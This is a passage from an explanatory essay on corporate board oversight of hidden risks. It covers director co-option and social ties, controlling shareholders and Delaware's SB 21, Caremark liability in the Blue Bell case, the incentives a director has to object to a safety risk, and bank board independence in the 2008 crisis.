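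Better financial disclosure also doesn't help much with dangers that companies have no reason to disclose. For example, directors wouldn't learn about the valve from a more precise profit forecast.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Keeping a second or third executive on the board can give directors more information. If the head of operations had a seat, directors could ask someone other than the chief executive about the plants, and warnings would pass through one fewer person. American companies have moved in the opposite direction. The chief executive was the only insider on 27% of S&P 500 boards in 2001 and on 39% in 2006, according to Spencer Stuart figures cited by Ravina and Sapienza.

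*Home Alone* (Zorn, Shropshire and colleagues, 2017) found that S&P 1500 companies whose chief executive was the only insider on the board tended to overpay that person, were more likely to commit financial misconduct, and performed worse. These links were weaker where analysts and large investors also watched the company. As with the fraud studies, a domineering chief executive could explain the correlation. Other executives may also be reluctant to contradict the chief executive in front of the directors. Still, the evidence is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that companies became more open if they met the rules by adding independent directors rather than by removing insiders.

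Having directors spend more time on oversight has mixed results. *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2011) looked at companies where most independent directors sat on at least two of the three main monitoring committees (audit, pay and nominations). These boards were better monitors in that they were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor results, they overpaid executives less, and their companies manipulated reported profits less. But the companies also made worse acquisitions, innovated less and seemed to be worth less overall. Endogeneity could explain some of these results.

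For risk oversight, the trade-off may be better than those results suggest. A software company's shareholders might reasonably accept weaker monitoring in exchange for more innovation, but people who live next to a chemical plant would not.

How directors spend the extra time also matters. Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2015), in *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity*, found that committees did 36% of boards' work before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and 47% after it. Boards were also doing more work in total, so directors spent more of their time in meetings without any inside directors. This makes it easier to criticise executives but harder to question them. Adams and colleagues found no sign that the change made companies more valuable, though their paper is a preliminary draft.

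The evidence that better disclosure helps is somewhat stronger than the evidence for more time, though it mainly concerns financial information. Most other remedies are supported by argument rather than evidence. For example, Adams and Ferreira's model predicts that chief executives would speak freely to their advisers if advising and monitoring were given to separate boards, similar to the two-tier boards in some European countries. This would work only if the advisers didn't pass on what they heard.

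Directors could also visit plants, employ their own staff, or let engineers and internal auditors report to them without going through the chief executive. A chief risk officer who reports to the board would serve the same purpose. These proposals most directly address how the engineer's warning was lost in the reporting chain, but the studies of profits and share prices provide almost no evidence on whether they work. NYSE companies must already set out directors' access to managers in their governance guidelines, but access alone is unlikely to be enough, because a director who has never heard of the valve has no reason to call the engineer.

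## Who appoints the directors and whether they can act against management

An independent director who learns of a danger can still fail to act on it. She may lose her seat if she opposes the chief executive, and she needs the votes of colleagues whom the chief executive probably helped choose. Boards seem to be more lenient with a chief executive when more of the directors joined during that person's tenure or share that person's background. At a company with a controlling shareholder, directors can be fully independent of management and still depend on that shareholder for their seats.

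### Why success weakens a board

Shareholders of large American companies nearly always elect the company's nominees. The 2003 rules made a committee of independent directors responsible for choosing the nominees at NYSE companies, but Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, point out that chief executives still at least approve the list.

*Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models how directors can monitor a chief executive who helped choose them. The existing directors and the chief executive bargain, openly or tacitly, over who fills each vacancy. The chief executive's bargaining power depends on how able the directors think he or she is compared with possible successors, and they revise that opinion as results come in.

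Suppose the directors expect any new chief executive to earn the company $100 million a year, and the present one earns $160 million in the first year. Some of that was probably luck, so the directors raise their estimate for this chief executive only halfway, to $130 million. Replacing the chief executive would now cost the company an expected $30 million a year, and to avoid that, the directors will accept someone friendlier to the chief executive for a vacant board seat. If profits had been $60 million, the estimate would have fallen to $80 million, and the directors could have filled the seat as they liked or looked for a new chief executive. Boards can therefore monitor new or struggling chief executives effectively, but they lose independence under successful ones.

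That is a problem for risk oversight, because directors judge ability by results, and taking a hidden risk can improve results for years. Suppose $20 million of the $160 million came from postponing repairs. Without that $20 million, the directors' estimate would have risen only to $120 million. Postponing the repairs made an accident more likely and also gave the chief executive more influence over the choice of directors who might have asked about them.

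### Directors who joined after the chief executive

Dismissing a chief executive after poor results is the clearest sign that a board is willing to act against management. Tung cites a 1988 study by Michael Weisbach, *Outside Directors and CEO Turnover*, in which chief executives left much more often after poor results if independent directors held at least 60% of the seats.

Coles and colleagues instead measured co-option, the share of a board's directors who joined after the chief executive took office. If nine of the chemicals company's ten directors are independent and six of those nine joined under the current chief executive, the board is 90% independent but 60% co-opted. Only three of its directors are independent and joined before the chief executive took office.

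In the study's sample of S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010, the average board was 69% independent and 47% co-opted, and the two measures were almost unrelated. The table shows the differences associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in co-option, or about three more co-opted directors on a board of ten.

| Outcome | Change with about three more co-opted directors |
|---|---|
| Link between poor share returns and dismissal | About two-thirds weaker |
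| Chief executive's annual pay | 7% higher (about $345,000) |
| Link between the chief executive's wealth and the share price | 12% weaker, but not statistically significant |
| Capital spending | 3% higher |

Board independence did little to explain dismissals once Coles and colleagues accounted for co-option. This doesn't necessarily contradict Weisbach. He studied a time when many boards had few independent directors, whereas most boards in the later sample had a majority of them.

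The finding on dismissals matters most for oversight, but the data behind it are rough. Companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive, so Coles and colleagues counted every chief executive who left before the age of 60 as dismissed, including those who left for better jobs. The pattern could also be innocent, because long-serving chief executives tend to have more co-opted boards, and directors who have watched a chief executive succeed for ten years should give less weight to one bad year than directors who have watched for two. The link remained when Coles and colleagues removed the part of co-option that time in office explains, though it lost statistical significance in one version with more controls.

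The result on capital spending is weak evidence about risk. Capital spending can also reduce risk, as when a company replaces a faulty valve, and the effect disappeared when companies were compared with others in their industry instead of with themselves over time.

Coles and colleagues also used the 2003 rules to address endogeneity. The rules were meant to make boards more independent, but they also made some boards more co-opted, because the independent directors whom companies had to add joined under the sitting chief executive. The results broadly agreed with those of the other tests, although this test may share the weaknesses that Atanasov and Black found in other studies of these rules. Investors also seem to distinguish co-opted directors from other independent directors, since they reacted more mildly to the sudden deaths of co-opted directors in Nguyen and Nielsen's study.

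### Friends, classmates and other weak ties

Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It Pays to Have Friends*, tested whether a shared background makes directors more lenient. According to Tung, they studied Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005 and looked for five possible ties between a director and the chief executive: attendance at the same university at about the same time, military service, home region, academic field and industry. They counted a director with at least two of these ties as socially dependent on the chief executive.

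Formal independence alone made no significant difference to the chief executive's pay, but total pay was $3.3 million lower where most directors were both formally and socially independent. Average total pay was $12.8 million. Chief executives' bonuses were about $734,000 higher when at least one member of a formally independent audit committee was socially dependent.

Hwang and Kim found that the extra pay at companies with socially dependent boards was followed by worse profits. This counts against the explanation that chief executives with hard jobs both deserve more pay and benefit from sympathetic advisers, because the extra pay should then have gone with better results. They also found that socially dependent boards were less likely to replace the chief executive. However, the evidence that these boards reacted less to poor results was not statistically significant, so the case that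 social ties weaken oversight rests mainly on pay. Tung adds that Hwang and Kim did not control for the share of directors who had joined after the chief executive. Chief executives may recruit people like themselves, so social ties and co-option could partly measure the same thing.

Evidence from the 2008 financial crisis is more relevant to tail risk. In *Do corporate boards affect firm performance?*, Francis, Hasan and Wu (2012) compared companies' total share returns over the crisis. Formal independence had no significant effect on returns. Returns were higher at companies with more "true independence", a measure that counts only outside directors with weaker connections to the chief executive. But these directors may not have caused the higher returns, since well-run companies may both choose such directors and be better prepared for a crisis.

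### When one shareholder chooses the board

Some companies have a controlling shareholder who can elect the whole board, sometimes without owning most of the company. Suppose a founder holds 20 million shares with ten votes each, and everyone else holds 80 million shares with one vote each. The founder owns 20% of the company but has 71% of the votes (200 million out of 280 million). A company can also attach voting control to a single special share, as Anthropic has done for its founders on most matters.

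Directors of a company controlled by its founder may have no ties to its managers and may readily dismiss a poor chief executive. A controlling shareholder can make a board stronger in this respect, because the directors have a powerful backer. But if the founder wants to sell the company a building at an inflated price, or to keep a profitable plant running despite warnings, a director who objects can expect to lose her seat at the next election.

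*Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017), by the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani, proposes letting the other shareholders elect some of the independent directors, or at least influence whether they keep their seats. These directors would have a special role in decisions where the controlling shareholder's interests conflict with those of other investors, such as the sale of the building. The controlling shareholder would still set the company's strategy.

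One objection is that a board with two constituencies could split into camps, and managers might tell it less, as in Adams and Ferreira's model. Another is that outside investors might elect people with agendas of their own. A third is that investors knew about the founder's control when they bought their shares, and presumably paid less for them. Limiting the special role to conflicts of interest partly answers the first two objections, but it also limits what the proposal could do about safety. The other shareholders profit from the plant too, so the directors they elect would not necessarily be quicker to close it.

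### How Delaware changed the presumption of independence

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts decide whether a director was independent enough to approve a disputed deal. These courts traditionally examined deals with controlling shareholders under a demanding test called "entire fairness", as Redburn, Ginsburg and Friedmann (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Heightened Protection for Controlling Stockholder Transactions*. In March 2025 the state enacted Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which created safe harbors. Under these, shareholders can't win damages over a deal or have a court undo it if the deal meets certain conditions, such as informed approval by disinterested directors acting in good faith and without gross negligence.

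SB 21 also made it harder to challenge a director's independence. Delaware courts presumed that directors were independent, and that presumption is now stronger if the company is listed on a stock exchange and its board has found that the director meets the exchange's independence rules. A shareholder can rebut it only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest in the deal or a material relationship with someone who does. If the deal involves a controlling shareholder, the board applies the exchange's tests as though that shareholder were the company. A recent job with the controlling shareholder would therefore count against a director, but under another clause, owing her seat to that shareholder is not by itself evidence against her.

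Ruth Hale's board has declared her independent under the NYSE's rules. Since the change, that declaration would give her extra protection in court if she approved a large share grant to the chief executive, her friend since university.

Supporters of the law feared that companies would leave Delaware and the state would lose their incorporation fees, according to Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended SB 21 for the state. They had some reason to worry. Fidelity National Financial, a title insurer, moved its incorporation to Nevada in June 2025, one day after a shareholder sued its directors. Supporters could also argue that the clause on nominations only confirmed existing law. If nomination by an interested party disqualified a director, hardly any director of a controlled company would qualify.

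Critics said that SB 21 broke with established law and took away powers that Delaware's constitution guarantees to its Court of Chancery, which hears these cases. Research on co-option and social ties gives them another argument, because it suggests that the exchanges' tests miss much of what makes directors lenient. Tung doubts that any list of forbidden ties could be complete and suggests relying more on judges to examine each case. In the Oracle case, for example, the judge considered the defendants' large gifts to Stanford, where both members of the special committee were professors. SB 21 leaves judges less room to consider such ties.

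Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, challenged the law in a suit over a $117 million asset purchase involving the company's controlling shareholder, Mondaq reports. He argued that the safe harbors unlawfully limited the Court of Chancery's powers and that applying them to past deals took away his existing right to sue. On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments, according to Duane Morris, a law firm.

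That June, the Court of Chancery applied the stronger presumption for the first time. In *Ayers v. Foley*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) dismissed a challenge to a $50 million share grant from Fidelity National Financial to its founder and chairman, William Foley. Three of the directors in dispute sat on boards of other companies that Foley led, and all three held small stakes in the owner of a professional hockey team he had also invested in. Will held that these ties were not material and that "a collection of trivial facts" would not be enough even when added together. Hwang and Kim's findings suggest instead that several weak ties can together affect how directors behave, but they describe an average across many boards, and a judge has to decide about particular people. Will did let the shareholder pursue a claim over the directors' own pay, because the directors who approved it were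 also receiving it.

SB 21 does not protect every board. In *Dodiya v. Franklin*, Will (2026) considered the sale of Whole Earth Brands, a sweetener maker, to a company controlled by the father of Whole Earth's chief executive, Michael Franklin. According to the complaint, Franklin secretly sent confidential information to his father's firm before it made an offer. The board asked him to promise in writing to stay out of the sale and suspended him when he refused, but later sent him confidential papers about the sale. Will found it conceivable that the board had been grossly negligent, so the safe harbor did not apply at that stage of the case. She still dismissed the claims against five of the seven directors, because the company's charter protected them from paying damages unless they had acted in bad faith.

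### Dismissing a chief executive and making it last

A board can legally dismiss the chief executive, but whether the decision lasts depends on people outside the boardroom. A controlling shareholder can replace the directors and bring the chief executive back. Senior staff can threaten to leave, and lenders or major customers can demand an explanation, as happened after OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. The dismissal studies count only chief executives who left, so they omit cases in which directors wanted to dismiss the chief executive but expected to fail.

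At Whole Earth, Franklin resigned as chief executive less than three months after his suspension, but kept his seat on the board. When the company asked shareholders to approve the sale to his father, it told them Franklin was expected to become chief executive of the combined business.

Hermalin and Weisbach's model suggests that a board can strengthen its position by having a good successor ready. In the earlier example, the chief executive's advantage was $30 million a year because the directors expected only $100 million from anyone else. If they had prepared an executive from whom they expected $125 million, the advantage would shrink to $5 million. Staff and lenders would also have less reason to panic.

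Even so, directors find it harder to defend dismissing someone over a danger than over poor results. Few people would object if the chemicals company's directors removed the chief executive after an explosion. If they acted earlier, they would have to justify the decision to investors who see record profits, and their main evidence would be an engineer's report about a valve that has not yet failed.

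## What directors without equity stand to gain or lose

Pressing for an early shutdown over a sticking valve takes work and can make a director unpopular. A director who owns no shares gets the same fee whether or not she does it. Economists have long argued that her reputation gives her a reason to do it anyway, because good monitors get more board seats. Directors do lose seats after public failures, but it is much less clear that they gain any by speaking up, and the expected reward for warning about a rare disaster is tiny. Lawsuits add little incentive, because directors almost never pay damages themselves.

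### Reputation as a substitute for ownership

Masulis traces the reputation argument to a 1980 paper by the economist Eugene Fama and a 1983 paper by Fama and Michael Jensen. Directors want other companies to see them as valuable monitors because that raises the value of their services. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) quotes Fama and Jensen's claim that outside directors "have incentives to develop reputations as experts in decision control", meaning the job of approving and checking what managers decide. A board seat is therefore partly a way for directors to show other companies that they are worth appointing. Fama and Jensen thought this signal was credible when directors earned little from the company directly.

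For this to work, outsiders must be able to tell a good monitor from a bad one, and the people who fill board seats must want good monitors. Both assumptions are doubtful, because boards meet in private and chief executives influence who joins them.

Directors seem to care about their reputations. *Reputation Incentives of Independent Directors* (2013) cites a 2012 survey in which directors named reputation as their top non-financial worry. In an older survey, by Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver, directors ranked five benefits of serving on a board. They put the chance to learn first and pay last, behind contributing to society. People may be reluctant to admit in a survey that they serve for the money, so pay could matter more than the ranking suggests.

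Reputation may also affect how hard directors work. Masulis and a co-author studied independent directors who sit on several boards. Companies did better when more of their independent directors ranked their seat there highly among the ones they held. These companies took fewer actions that hurt shareholders and directors' reputations, and more that helped them. The researchers attribute this to directors working harder where their reputations are most at stake. But prestigious seats usually pay more too, so it is hard to separate the effect of reputation from that of money. In either case, a small, obscure company with a dangerous plant may get only the attention its directors have left over from their other boards.

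### What happens to directors after a public failure

Srinivasan (2005), in *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors*, followed the independent directors of 409 American companies that corrected their published accounts between 1997 and 2001. Among directors of companies that revised their profits downwards, 48% had left the board within three years, compared with 33% at companies with similar performance that had not corrected their accounts and 28% at companies that revised their profits upwards.

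Directors of the companies that had overstated their profits also lost 25% of their seats on other boards. The losses were larger after more serious restatements and for audit committee members, who are directly responsible for overseeing the accounts. Comparing audit committee members with other directors of the same company is useful because they all went through the same bad results and publicity.

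Fich and Shivdasani (2007), in *Financial fraud, director reputation, and shareholder wealth*, similarly found that after shareholders sued a company for financial fraud, its outside directors lost a significant number of seats on other boards. Unlike in Srinivasan's study, they were no more likely than usual to leave the sued company's board. Again, the losses were larger when the alleged fraud was more severe and when the director had more responsibility for catching it.

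Srinivasan could not rule out that some of these directors left voluntarily. In a dissertation on restatements between 1997 and 2003, Pozner found that outside directors left more often when the board was more independent, which suggests that they chose to leave. A director who quits to avoid embarrassment is still protecting her reputation, but other companies haven't punished her.

A more serious problem is that a restatement means someone found the error. Srinivasan points out that it can show that an audit committee did its job or that it failed. Outsiders can't easily tell which, so a director who uncovers a fraud may lose board seats along with the colleagues who missed it. If directors' careers suffer when bad news comes out, they have a reason to prevent problems, but also a reason not to look for them, or to resign quietly before anyone else finds them.

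### Whether the market rewards vigilance or agreeableness

American companies do not publish how each director voted, so it is hard to study what happens to directors who object. China has required listed companies to disclose dissenting votes since 2004. Jiang and colleagues collected 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director voted no or abstained. They compared directors who voted on the same proposal at the same company, so differences between companies could not explain why one director dissented and another did not.

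Dissent occurred at only about 0.6% of board meetings, and only 5.9% of independent directors ever dissented. Those who did were more likely to be young, appear in the newspapers and hold several board seats, which fits the idea that directors with more to gain from a good reputation try harder to keep it. Lawyers dissented most, while chief executives and chairmen of other companies dissented least, as did directors with social ties to the company's leaders.

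The results for their careers were mixed:

| | Dissenting directors | Other directors |
|---|---|---|
| Left the board before their term ended | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Reappointed for another term | 44.6% | 55.6% |
| Extra seats gained at other companies within three years | 0.15 more than colleagues | – |

A director hoping for reappointment loses about 0.11 of a seat on average by dissenting and gains 0.15 of a seat elsewhere, so she comes out only slightly ahead. This estimate is rough because only the second figure adjusts for differences between directors. The gains went to directors who were not yet well known.

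Chinese directors also had reason to dissent to protect themselves from regulators. When a company was punished for wrongdoing, its independent directors had a 44% chance of being penalized too. Dissenting on a related proposal cut that to about 31%. Colleagues who had stayed silent seemed to get some of the same protection, which gives each director a reason to wait for someone else to object.

*Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* examines the formal opinions that Chinese independent directors publish, and its findings are less encouraging. Investors valued critical opinions, but the directors who gave them did not gain more board seats in the long run. The paper suggests that companies prefer lax monitors and that controlling shareholders often decide who gets a seat.

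The American evidence suggests that there are two markets for directors. Well-run companies may well want vigilant directors, while the companies that most need oversight prefer agreeable ones. Srinivasan cites a 2003 study by Coles and Hoi of companies that could opt out of a state law protecting managers from takeovers. Directors of companies that opted out were three times as likely to gain new seats as directors of companies that kept the protection. Fich and Shivdasani found that directors linked to a fraud were most likely to lose their seats at companies with stronger governance, and that those companies rose in value when the directors left.

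Dissent also had greater consequences in China than it would in an American boardroom. About 92% of the disputed proposals passed anyway, but the share price fell by 2% to 2.6% around the announcement, banks lent less, and regulators nearly always opened an investigation. None of this happens when an American director votes against management in private, and other companies may never learn of her vote.

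### The Caremark duty and the Blue Bell case

Fear of a lawsuit could motivate directors whose careers do not depend on vigilance. Directors can break the Caremark duty, named after a 1996 Delaware case, by making no real effort to set up a reporting system, or by setting one up and then knowingly ignoring the information it produces. Both count as bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness, and a board that tried but did it badly has not broken the duty.

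The best-known example is the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. In early 2015, the bacterium listeria contaminated its plants and products, and three people died. Blue Bell recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers. It then ran so short of cash that it had to accept new investment on terms that hurt existing shareholders. One of them, Jack Marchand, sued the directors and two executives.

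In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court summarized the complaint's allegations, which it had to accept as true at that stage (Strine, 2019). From 2009 onwards, inspectors had found problems such as condensation dripping into cartons and open containers of ingredients. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew about them, but the minutes of board meetings recorded no discussion of listeria. In September 2014 the head of operations told directors that a sanitation audit "went well". The board first discussed the contamination in February 2015, two days after a limited recall began.

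Marchand brought a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. He had to clear two hurdles before he could even collect evidence from the other side:

1. The board normally decides whether a company sues anyone, so he had to show that a majority of directors could not judge the matter impartially. He needed eight, and the lower court accepted only seven. The Supreme Court added W.J. Rankin, a retired finance chief who owed his career to the chief executive's family. The family had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a university building after him.
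2. He had to set out facts suggesting bad faith. The lower court thought he was merely complaining that Blue Bell's safety controls had worked badly. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the board itself seemed to have had no system at all. No committee watched food safety, the directors set aside no regular time for it, and no rule required managers to tell them about it.

Strine stressed that Blue Bell made only one product, so food safety was central to its survival. A company with fifty product lines might have more trouble showing which risks its board must monitor, but it might also find it easier to defend missing one.

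Marchand died before the case reached trial in early 2026, and his estate continued it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), it was the first Caremark claim ever tried, and the directors would probably win even though their testimony had raised doubts about how they monitored safety. A company executive testified that Blue Bell had found possible listeria in its ice cream in 2011, and that the chief executive at the time stopped further tests and sent the products out for sale (Bloomberg Law, *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*, 2026). If so, the directors might not have learned much from a reporting system that ran through the chief executive.

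### Why directors almost never pay

Suppose the valve at the chemicals company fails, the company loses $100 million, and a shareholder sues Ruth Hale and the other directors. Three kinds of protection could keep Hale from paying with her own money.

The first is an exculpation clause in the company's charter, like the one that protected most of Whole Earth's directors. It covers even gross carelessness, so it would probably protect Hale if she accepted the assurance about the October shutdown without reading the engineer's report. It can't cover bad faith, so Caremark claims have to allege bad faith.

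The second is indemnity, a promise by the company to cover a director's legal costs and, in some suits, the damages, as long as she acted in good faith. In a derivative suit, the company can pay her lawyers but not the damages, because those are owed to the company itself.

Insurance fills much of that gap. Companies buy directors' and officers' insurance, which pays for legal defence and settlements. Some buy a separate policy for directors that still pays out if the company goes bankrupt or its executives turn out to be dishonest.

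Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, tried to find every case since 1980 in which outside directors of an American public company had paid damages or legal costs out of their own pockets. Public records rarely show who paid, so they also interviewed lawyers at 91 firms, along with insurers, brokers and regulators. They found thirteen cases in about 25 years, and ten involved failures of oversight. For comparison, shareholders filed 3,239 federal securities suits against public companies between 1991 and 2004.

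Only one of the thirteen payments followed a trial, in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors had sold their company without informing themselves properly. The buyer paid most of what insurance did not cover and asked each director to give $135,000 to charity. The former chief executive paid for several directors who could not easily afford it. The largest payments came from the accounting scandals at WorldCom, where twelve outside directors paid $24.75 million, and Enron, where ten paid $14.5 million across two settlements.

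Black and colleagues describe these two cases as close to a "perfect storm", in which the company is insolvent, the likely damages exceed its insurance, and the plaintiffs have a strong securities law claim against directors with money. Otherwise, they argue, a lawsuit harms a careless director mainly through lost time, aggravation and damage to reputation. Srinivasan's results support this. Shareholders sued only 78 of the 2,016 directors in that study, mostly ones who had sold shares while the accounts were wrong, and no director paid any part of a settlement whose terms were known. Cheffins and Black, in *Outside Director Liability Across Countries*, found that directors abroad also face very little risk of paying personally.

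The count ends in 2005, so it does not cover the rise in Caremark claims. Directors are also not always insured. Blue Bell's directors went to trial without coverage, according to Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026), although insurers have paid to settle such claims at many other companies.

Making directors pay more often would not necessarily improve oversight. Black and colleagues warn that capable people may turn down board seats and that those who accept may become too cautious. Yang reports in *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice* that more directors resigned after China sharply raised the fines for failing to detect false accounts, particularly those at companies more likely to be misreporting and those more concerned about their reputations. These directors often raised the alarm before leaving by voting against proposals about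 the accounts, but the companies that most needed careful directors still lost them.

### Caremark rulings since 2023

Several Caremark claims survived motions to dismiss in the two years after *Marchand*, according to *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. Results have been more mixed since 2023. In a case that year about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that executives also have a duty of oversight, but it dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the problem.

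In September 2025 a Delaware court refused to dismiss most of a suit against former directors and executives of Teligent, a bankrupt drug maker. The suit alleges that they failed to set up and maintain systems for overseeing compliance with drug regulations, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*. An administrator appointed after the bankruptcy brought the suit. Such an administrator is a more dangerous opponent for directors than a single shareholder, and a bankrupt company may have no money to indemnify them.

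The court also allowed claims to proceed against some directors of eXp World Holdings who allegedly failed to respond to clear warnings of sexual misconduct, according to the law firm Akin Gump (2026). But in August 2026 it dismissed a suit against Boeing's directors, ruling that directors are not liable if they reasonably believe they are meeting their oversight duty, according to Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026), whose firm represents Boeing.

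These rulings give boards a strong reason to have a safety committee, put safety on the agenda and keep minutes of the discussion. They give directors much less reason to ask good questions. If the chemicals company's board reviewed safety every quarter and saw the 97% figure with its green dot each time, a court would probably find that the board had made a good-faith effort, even though the directors never learned about the valve.

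### What an objection is worth to the director who makes it

Suppose Hale has sold her shares and now takes her fee of $300,000 a year in cash. She expects to serve four more years, so the seat is worth $1.2 million to her. If she insisted that the unit close at once, her chance of losing the seat would rise by ten percentage points, an expected loss of $120,000.

If the board overrules her and the valve then fails, people may learn that she objected. Say that being known as the director who was right, instead of one of those who let it happen, is worth $1 million to her in future seats and fees. Her expected gain is:

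(chance she is right × chance anyone finds out × $1 million) − (10% × $1.2 million)

The table compares the valve with an accounting problem that will probably come to light soon.

| | Accounting problem | Valve fails while she is on the board | Valve fails years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance she is right | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Chance anyone finds out she objected | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Expected reward | $300,000 | $12,000 | $2,000 |
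| Expected cost | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Net gain from objecting | +$180,000 | −$108,000 | −$118,000 |

The director can expect to gain from objecting to the accounting problem, but not from objecting to the valve. If there were a 60% chance that others would learn of her objection, she would need to be at least 20% sure that the valve would fail for objecting to be worthwhile. Even if everyone were certain to learn of it, her expected reward would rise only to $20,000, which is still too little to justify objecting.

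The company and its neighbours could still badly need her to object. A 2% chance of a failure that would do $500 million of damage is an expected loss of $10 million, while closing the unit early might cost $4 million.

The example also assumes that her colleagues overrule her. If she persuades them, the valve never fails, so she avoids blame for an accident but gets no credit for preventing one. The chief executive may remember her mainly for two weeks of lost production.

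These numbers leave out conscience, which could easily outweigh them. Many trustees of nonprofit hospitals work without pay. But a company can't count on finding directors who will repeatedly act against their own interests, particularly if the chief executive helps choose them.

### Directors with shares and directors without

The usual argument for giving directors shares is that they will work harder if they gain when the company does well. A director who owns shares has a personal reason to oppose an overpriced merger or an undeserved bonus. Some investors want mutual fund directors to own shares in the funds they oversee for the same reason. A director without shares lacks this incentive to work hard, but also lacks a shareholder's reason to favour profits over safety.

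In a large company, though, a director's stake may be too small to affect a decision like the one about the valve. Suppose the chemicals company is worth $3 billion, so the $3 million of shares Hale used to own was 0.1% of it. Closing the unit would have cost her $4,000 through her shares. If the company had to pay for all the damage from an accident, preventing it would have saved her an expected $10,000, leaving her $6,000 better off. If the company paid only $100 million and its neighbours bore the rest, her expected saving would have been $2,000, leaving her $2,000 worse off. Both the gain and the loss are far smaller than the $120,000 she risks by annoying the chief executive.

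A director's shares would matter much more in a decision about the company's future. If giving up a profitable but dangerous product would cut the share price by 10%, a director with $3 million in shares would lose $300,000, more than she could expect to lose by objecting to anything. A director without shares would have a clear advantage in this decision because she wouldn't face that loss.

Owning shares can also tempt directors to keep quiet about bad news, since they can sell before it becomes public, as some in Ravina and Sapienza's study seem to have done. Directors without shares can't profit this way, although they can still resign to protect their reputations.

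A director without shares still has an interest in keeping her seat. Paying her more in cash makes that seat more valuable, so she risks more by objecting. If the fee in the example were $30,000 instead of $300,000, the expected cost of objecting would fall from $120,000 to $12,000, which equals the expected reward. But a low fee might attract people with less time for the job or less need to take it seriously.

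Limiting directors' terms is another way to reduce what they have to lose. Independent directors in China can serve at most two terms at a company. Jiang and colleagues found that directors in their first term, who could hope for reappointment, were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than second-term colleagues voting on the same proposal. Experience did not seem to explain the difference. If Hale were in her last year and the board could not remove her early, she would risk little by objecting. But she would first have to find out about the valve, and a fixed term gives her no extra reason to look for problems.

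## Bank board independence and the 2008 financial crisis

Financial companies with more outside directors lost more of their shareholders' money in the crisis of 2007–2008. The main study of these losses found no clear sign that such companies had taken more risk beforehand. They seem to have lost more partly because they sold new shares when prices were low, which hurt existing shareholders but made the companies safer. Studies of risk itself have had conflicting results, and there is very little evidence on whether banks with independent boards were less likely to fail.

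### Why a director loyal to shareholders may approve a bad gamble

Banks are hard for independent directors to oversee. Outsiders struggle to judge a bank's loans and trading positions, and a bank can change its risks quickly, so independent directors know much less than managers do. Banks also borrow much more than other companies. *Corporate governance of banks* (De Haan and Vlahu, 2013) puts the typical bank's leverage ratio at about 10, or roughly ten dollars of assets for each dollar of shareholders' money. The state insures many deposits, so depositors have little reason to watch what the bank does with their money.

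Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets and owes $92 billion to depositors and other lenders, which leaves $8 billion for shareholders. Its executives propose a large bet on mortgages, with a 50% chance of raising the value of the bank's assets to $110 billion and a 50% chance of reducing it to $84 billion.

| $ billion | No gamble | Gamble pays off | Gamble fails | Average with gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
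| Assets | 100 | 110 | 84 | 97 |
| Paid to depositors and lenders | 92 | 92 | 84 | 88 |
| Left for shareholders | 8 | 18 | 0 | 9 |

On average, the gamble lowers the bank's value by $3 billion, but shareholders gain $1 billion. They keep all the profit if it succeeds, and limited liability caps their loss at their $8 billion stake if it fails. Depositors and lenders lose $4 billion on average, and the state bears whatever part of that it has insured. A director who fully understood the gamble, had no ties to the chief executive and cared only about shareholders would vote for it.

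The result depends on how much the bank owes. If it owed only $40 billion, shareholders would start with $60 billion and end up with either $70 billion or $44 billion. Their average would fall to $57 billion, so the same director would vote no. Lenders to an ordinary company might also charge more interest or refuse to finance the gamble, but insured depositors have no need to.

De Haan and Vlahu point out that chief executives tend to want less risk than shareholders do, so a board trying to maximise shareholders' wealth would encourage more of it. This is the same conflict between shareholders and lenders that Bradley and Chen thought explained their results on borrowing costs. But bank directors also have reasons to be cautious, because regulators expect them to keep the bank sound and a failure would damage their reputations. Theory alone therefore does not settle whether independent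 directors make banks safer.

Risk oversight at banks matters to the public because governments pay to resolve banking crises. De Haan and Vlahu cite an estimate, based on 147 crises since the 1970s, that resolving one costs about 13% of a year's national income on average.

### Which shareholders lost most

Banks in the same country had very different losses in the crisis. By January 2008, Citigroup had lost $18 billion on subprime mortgages and JPMorgan Chase had lost $1.3 billion. *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) tested whether boards and shareholders could explain such differences. The sample was 296 listed financial companies in 30 countries, each with more than $10 billion in assets: 177 banks, 100 insurers and 19 brokerage and trading companies.

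Erkens and colleagues recorded who sat on each company's board in December 2006, then followed its shares from January 2007 to September 2008, just before the largest government rescues began. They counted every director who was not a full-time employee as independent, so the study is about outside directors, who held 82% of seats on average.

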